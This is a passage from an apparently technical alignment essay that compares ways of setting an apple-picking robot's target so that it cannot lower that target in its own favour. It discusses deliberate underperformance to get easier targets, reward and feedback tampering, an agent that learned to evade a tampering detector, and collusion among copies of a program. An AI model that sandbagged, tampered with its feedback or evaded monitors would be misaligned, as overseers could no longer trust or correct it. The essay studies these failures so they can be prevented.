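A good proposal therefore has to pass two tests. It passes the *incentive test* if the agent cannot gain by moving its estimate, whether through the gradient, the training data, an explicit report or selection by an outer loop. It passes the *tracking test* if the target goes up when the apple-picking robot's maximum daily harvest rises from 10 apples to 20.

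A frozen target of 8 passes the incentive test but fails the tracking test. A target of 80% of the robot's own forecast fails the incentive test. It also fails the tracking test if the robot stops picking when it reaches its target, because its records then never contain a harvest above 8. Stop-gradients don't fix the forecast-based target, because they block only influence through gradients. Delayed copies only make the target change more slowly, and swapping environments doesn't help if the robot keeps its forecaster.

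An honest forecaster alone can't keep the target in line with how much fruit the orchard's trees hold. Someone also has to try to pick more now and then, or find out in some other way how much is there.

### A bound from a learner with no stake

The designer could train a second learner to pick as many apples as possible, and set the robot's target at 80% of that learner's estimate. While the maximum harvest is 10 apples, the target is 8. If the maximum doubles, the estimate rises towards 20 and the target towards 16. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one harvest a day, the target passes 12 after seven days and 15 after 20 days.

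The second learner gets no reward when the robot beats its target, so it has no incentive to lower its estimate. Dumas's separately trained bounds already had this property. They were too low because they learned slowly, which more training can fix.

The robot can still regain its influence over the bound in several ways. If the two learners share network layers, training the robot can change the bound. If the second learner learns from the robot's harvests instead of its own, the robot can keep the bound low by staying out of the north field.

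An outer loop can also undo the separation. Suppose it compares two pairs of a robot and a bound learner. Both robots pick 10 apples, but one bound is 10 and the other is 6. The targets are 8 and 4.8, so the surpluses are 2 and 5.2, and the loop copies the pair with the inaccurate bound. To prevent this, the designer has to select the bound learners on their own harvests and compare the robots against a common target.

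### Does this bring the maximizer back?

The SatisfIA group chose targets because maximizing can lead to extreme actions, so it seems odd to build a maximizer to restrain another agent. If the second learner works in a real orchard, it might break branches to reach the last apples or take apples from the neighbor's trees.

The second learner only has to produce a number, so it can train in a simulated orchard or on records of past harvests, without acting on real trees. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method with this structure, in which a program fits models of the environment and the reward to observed data, then trains a policy only against those models. The policy's actions in the simulation can't directly affect the world outside it.

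I find this reply convincing about the maximizer's actions but not about the number it produces. Suppose the simulated learner discovers that it could get 30 apples by raiding the neighbor's trees, when honest picking yields at most 20. The target is then 24, and the robot can reach it only by raiding the trees too. The designer could forbid such plans in the simulation, but he would have to think of them first, and he needs a target partly because he can't list every bad plan.

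The estimate can also be too high by accident. Suppose the learner compares ten plans that would each yield 10 apples, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 13.1, which sets a target of 10.5. The robot then picks every apple it can and still falls short, so it acts as a maximizer even though the target was meant to leave some slack. The designer can remove this bias by estimating the winning plan's value again from fresh data.

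Records have a different weakness, which is that they can't show what nobody has tried. If every past harvest stopped at 8, neither the records nor a simulator built from them will show that the maximum has risen to 20. Someone has to collect new evidence, either by counting the apples on a few trees or by letting the maximizer work for a morning under supervision. The supervised trial is probably acceptable in an orchard, but less so where even a short spell of maximizing could do serious harm.

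### Learning only from episodes that ignored the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose another separation for AI systems that only answer questions. They worry that such an "oracle" could manipulate people through its answers. In their design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is

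I · S(outcome, answer)

where S is the score and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn something only when its answer has no readers, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a *counterfactual oracle*.

One test of the idea used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was hidden, profits ranged from 25 down to 0. When investors could read it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have earned with the prediction hidden, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. Under this formula, a network that perfectly predicts profits when its predictions are hidden has an average squared error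 of about 19 when they are published.

The designer may want this mismatch in a target. The self-consistent forecast for that company is 10.5, but much of that comes from the forecast's own influence. The hidden-case forecast of 6 measures the company without that influence.

In the orchard, the program could ignore the forecast on a random 5% of days and have the robot pick as much as it can. The forecaster would learn only from those days. If the maximum doubled, the forecast would rise from 10 to 20 and the target from 8 to 16. But if the robot worked to a fixed target of 8 on those days, the forecast would stay at 8 and the design would fail the tracking test.

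Holding out 5% of 1,000 days gives the forecast only 50 observations to learn from. If harvests have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of their average is 2/√50, or about 0.28 apples. Learning from all 1,000 days would reduce it to 0.06. The forecast also reacts slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs seven held-out days to get halfway from 10 to 20, which takes about 140 days in total.

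*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) does not hold out real episodes, because it does the hiding only in the system's planning model. This avoids losing the 5% but makes the answer depend on that model.

### Holding back on the held-out days

Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle does not value later episodes. A robot that does can deliberately underperform on the held-out days, and it has more reason to do so than before.

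Suppose the robot earns a point for each apple above its target, and above a fixed level on held-out days. Picking one apple fewer on a held-out day costs it 1 point and lowers the forecast by 0.1, so each later target drops by 0.08. On average, 19 ordinary days pass before the next held-out day, when the effect shrinks by a tenth. Without discounting, the easier targets are worth

0.08 × 19 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 15.2 points

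When the forecaster learned from every day, the same sacrifice was worth only 0.8 points. Each held-out episode counts for much more, so the robot gains from the sacrifice if it values each day at more than about 93% of the day before.

The designer can fix much of this by not telling the robot which days are held out. The robot would then have to leave apples unpicked every day to be sure of doing so on the held-out days. Each apple left on the tree would lose the robot 1 point and gain it 0.05 × 15.2 = 0.76 points on average, so the robot would come out ahead only if picking the apple used battery charge worth more than 0.24 points. Hiding the held-out days works for a robot that always tries for more apples. But a robot that stops at its target has to know the target, so it can probably tell when the program has ignored the forecast.

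Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. Similarly, if the designer uses a second robot's forecast on held-out days, he no longer learns what happens without a forecast.

### Random targets and reweighted scores

The designer could also have the forecaster predict the return for each possible target, and then choose the target partly by lottery. Economists have studied this arrangement in *decision markets*, where experts predict the effect of each available action before someone chooses one. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that only the predictions for the chosen action can be checked, so an expert may gain by steering the choice. Lovén and colleagues credit a 2014 article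 by Chen and colleagues with the exact remedy, in which the decision-maker commits to a lottery that gives every action some chance, and divides the score for the chosen action's prediction by the probability that the lottery gave that action.

If target i has probability pᵢ and its forecast earns an expected score Sᵢ, the forecaster expects

Σ pᵢ · (Sᵢ / pᵢ) = Σ Sᵢ

Reweighting cancels the probabilities of the targets, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. Without reweighting, the forecaster cut its squared error from 9 to 0 by predicting 1 apple for a target of 8, instead of the true average of 8, which steered the designer to the target of 2. With reweighting, its expected squared error is 9 if it forecasts honestly, whichever target is more likely, and 7² + 9 = 58 if it gives the false forecast.

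According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't have to know the lottery's probabilities, as long as they trust that every action has a chance of being picked. But the lottery has to pick bad actions sometimes, and Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that making those actions rare leads to highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses. If the target of 8 comes up one day in a hundred, the lying forecaster loses nothing on the other 99 days and an average of 5,800 on that one. Such a signal would be hard to use in training a learning program.

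The lottery passes the tracking test if it includes targets well above the current maximum. A target of 20 yields 10 apples before the change and 20 after it. If the list includes 8, 16 and 20, the forecaster gets data on the change the next time the lottery draws 20, and 80% of the largest predicted return rises from 8 to 16. If the list had no target above 8, the forecaster would never get that data.

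Reweighting protects only the score. Lovén and colleagues note that it can't correct for a stake intrinsic to the agent. Suppose the robot also keeps its surplus, and a lie raises the chance that its target is 2 rather than 8 from 10% to 90%. The lie then gains it 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points a day on average. To remove that incentive, the designer would have to give the forecasting to a critic that earns only the score, as under role separation.

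Some methods avoid the lottery, but they need outside information or other forecasters. Wang and Pfeiffer score experts against a proxy, which in their basic mechanism is a private signal that the decision-maker already has. In their simulations, learning agents performed nearly as well as a model with access to everyone's information. In the orchard, the owner could secretly count the blossoms and pay forecasters for predicting the count, though he could then also base the target on the count. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that a lender can simply choose the borrowers most likely to repay and keep strict incentives for honesty, because people are still uncertain about the decision when they report. A single robot that knows its target rule doesn't have that uncertainty.

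### Scoring every plan against today's target

Several of these designs still leave an incentive, because a poor harvest today makes tomorrow's target easier. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) would count a deliberately poor harvest as *feedback tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the information that trains its reward function. One solution in the paper is *current-RF optimization* (RF stands for reward function), in which the agent scores future results with its current reward function, even if it expects that function to change.

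In the two-level example of the ratchet effect, the agent's first target was 5 and its later targets were 80% of its first output. The table gives its total over three periods.

| First output | Scored against the actual targets | Scored against today's target of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 15 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 11 |

The agent now prefers to produce 10. Its target still rises to 8 in the next period, when the agent makes a new plan and scores that plan against 8. The method therefore removes the reason to hold back without freezing the target.

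The designer has to hold the number constant, not just the formula. If the agent scores the future with "80% of whatever the forecast is then", it still gains from a low forecast.

An agent that has to hit its target exactly can have the opposite problem. Suppose today's target is 8 apples, and a morning in the north field would reveal that the robot can pick 20. Tomorrow it would aim for 16, which would miss today's target by 8. So it has a reason to avoid the north field and keep its target at 8. The designer can prevent this by having the robot plan as though its future self will also aim for 8.

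Scoring by today's target is easiest in an agent that plans explicitly. For one that learns by trial and error, the training program would have to score later harvests against the earlier target, and an outer loop would have to do the same. The method can't help when an explicit report sets today's target, because that target doesn't exist until the agent makes the report.

### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

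Uesato and colleagues study agents that can corrupt their own feedback. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks its supervisor about the other, and the training program uses the answer to update only the action the agent asked about.

Suppose picking properly deserves an approval of 6 and holding back deserves 4. Holding back also lowers the target, which adds 5 to any approval the robot receives that day. With ordinary feedback, holding back scores 9 and picking properly scores 6. With decoupled feedback and an even chance of carrying out each action, the robot receives the bonus of 5 half the time, whichever action it asks about. Picking properly then averages 8.5 and holding back 6.5. The bonus adds the same 2.5 to both averages, so it cancels out of the comparison, just as a baseline cancels out of an expected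 policy gradient.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Its feedback depends on the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10. All results are averages of two training runs.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
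| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which the agents maximized at each step without regard for later approval. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by half or more. The failed detector had worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the new agent, which had, learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. An audit of suspiciously low forecasts could fail in the same way if the agent trains against it.

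The theory assumes that tampering changes the feedback on every action by the same amount. Lowering the target does this when the evaluator rewards surplus, but not when it gives a pass or a fail. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point. Picking 10 apples always passes but uses extra battery charge worth 0.4 points, while picking 6 passes only if the target has been lowered. If the robot picks 6 with probability p, and doing so lowers that day's target to 5, then asking about 6 earns an average of p and asking about 10 earns 0.6. Once the robot picks 6 more than 60% of the time, decoupled feedback strengthens its habit of picking 6.

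The supervisor also has to know what the other action would have achieved. In the experiments, the approval came from a network trained on the secure rewards. If that network stops learning, it will keep scoring the robot against a maximum of 10 after the real maximum has reached 20. Decoupled approval therefore passes the tracking test only if the supervisor has its own source of up-to-date information, such as a bound from a learner with no stake.

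### Leaving out the path through the forecast

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows that these last two methods are versions of a more general one. The designer marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that the agent shouldn't use it as a means to an end. The agent then scores each action only by the effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate the score, it replaces the delicate part's actual value with the value it would have had after some default action.

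In the earlier example, picking 26 apples instead of 44 lowered tomorrow's target from 39.52 to 38.08. With a default harvest of 44, the program scores both choices as though tomorrow's target were 39.52, so the robot gains nothing by lowering it. The real target still changes with the actual harvests.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him, but an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way because the program scores the short way as though the person were still there.

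They then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. When it pushed the person in by accident, it then took the short way. Both tests require this behavior of a target, since the agent doesn't try to cause the change but does respond to it.

Their second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service and treated users' preferences as the delicate part. They changed the score that the outer loop used to select recommenders, which shows that the method can be applied to incentives that arise through selection. Over 100 runs, the method slowed preference drift with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even when recommendations were random.

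The same limit applies to the robot that aims for 80% of its last harvest. Its forecast falls through drift, so removing an incentive doesn't help. Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove this.

The default value must not depend on the robot's action. Beyond a single step, the designer generally can't find it by experiment, so he needs a simulator or further assumptions. A target rule is easier to handle than a user's opinions, because the designer has the code and can rerun the forecaster's update with a different harvest. He still has to choose the default harvest. If he uses yesterday's harvest, a robot that plans over several days can influence the default.

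### Targets set by other agents' results

In 1985, the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed separating a regulated monopoly's prices from its own costs. A company has less reason to cut its costs if the regulator bases the company's prices on them. Under *yardstick competition*, the regulator uses the costs of similar companies instead, so each company keeps what it saves.

Ten robots in similar orchards could work the same way, with each target set at 80% of the other nine robots' average harvest, so a robot can't lower its own target by picking less. If the maximum harvest rises to 20 apples in every orchard and the robots earn a point for every apple above target, they all pick 20 and the targets rise to 16. But if they stop picking when they reach their targets, the harvests shrink by 20% a day, as they did for one robot alone.

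The robots could still gain if they all picked fewer apples. A robot gives up one point for each apple it leaves on the tree, but this lowers the other nine robots' targets by 0.8 points in total. The group therefore gains if picking an apple uses battery charge worth more than 0.2 points. Robots that run copies of the same program might all pick fewer apples without communicating, especially if the designer trains them on their combined surplus. A robot could also gain a little by obstructing the others.

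Peer targets follow only changes that the peers share. If one orchard's maximum doubles while the others stay at 10, its robot keeps a target of 8. If disease instead cuts that orchard's maximum to 5, the robot still has to find 8 apples, which is now impossible. The designer can adjust for differences he can measure, such as the number of trees, but he then has to forecast how much those differences matter.

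### The proposals compared

The four middle columns of the table cover the incentive test, and the last column covers the tracking test. "Closed" means the agent can't gain by that route, as long as any stated condition holds.

| Source of the target or method of scoring | Gradient | Data | Explicit report | Selection | Does the target go from 8 to 16? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the agent's own forecast | Open | Open | Open | Open | Only if the agent picks more than its target |
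| Frozen target | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | No |
| Bound from a learner with no stake | Closed if they share no parameters | Closed if the learner has its own data | Closed | Closed if selection treats the two separately | Yes, if the learner's data include the higher harvests |
| Forecast from held-out episodes | Closed if only accuracy trains the forecaster | Open to an agent that values later episodes | Closed if the forecaster earns nothing else | Closed if only held-out scores count | Yes, if the agent does all it can in those episodes |
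| Random targets with reweighting | Closed if only the score trains the forecaster | Open to an agent that values later episodes | Closed if the forecaster earns only the score | Closed if selection uses only the score | Yes, if the lottery includes a target of 20 |
| Scoring by today's target | Closed | Closed if the agent plans as though its target won't change | Open | Closed if the outer loop rescores results the same way | Yes, if harvests reveal the rise |
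| Decoupled approval | Closed | Closed if a lower target adds equally to all feedback | Closed on the same condition | Open if selection uses the approval received | Only if the supervisor learns of the rise |
| Path-specific objective | Closed | Closed if the default is independent of the agent | Closed on the same condition | Closed if the outer loop uses the same objective | Yes, if harvests reveal the rise |
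| Results of peers | Closed if they share no parameters | Closed to one agent, open to a group | Closed | Closed unless it selects whole groups | Yes, if the peers' maximum rises too and they pick all they can |
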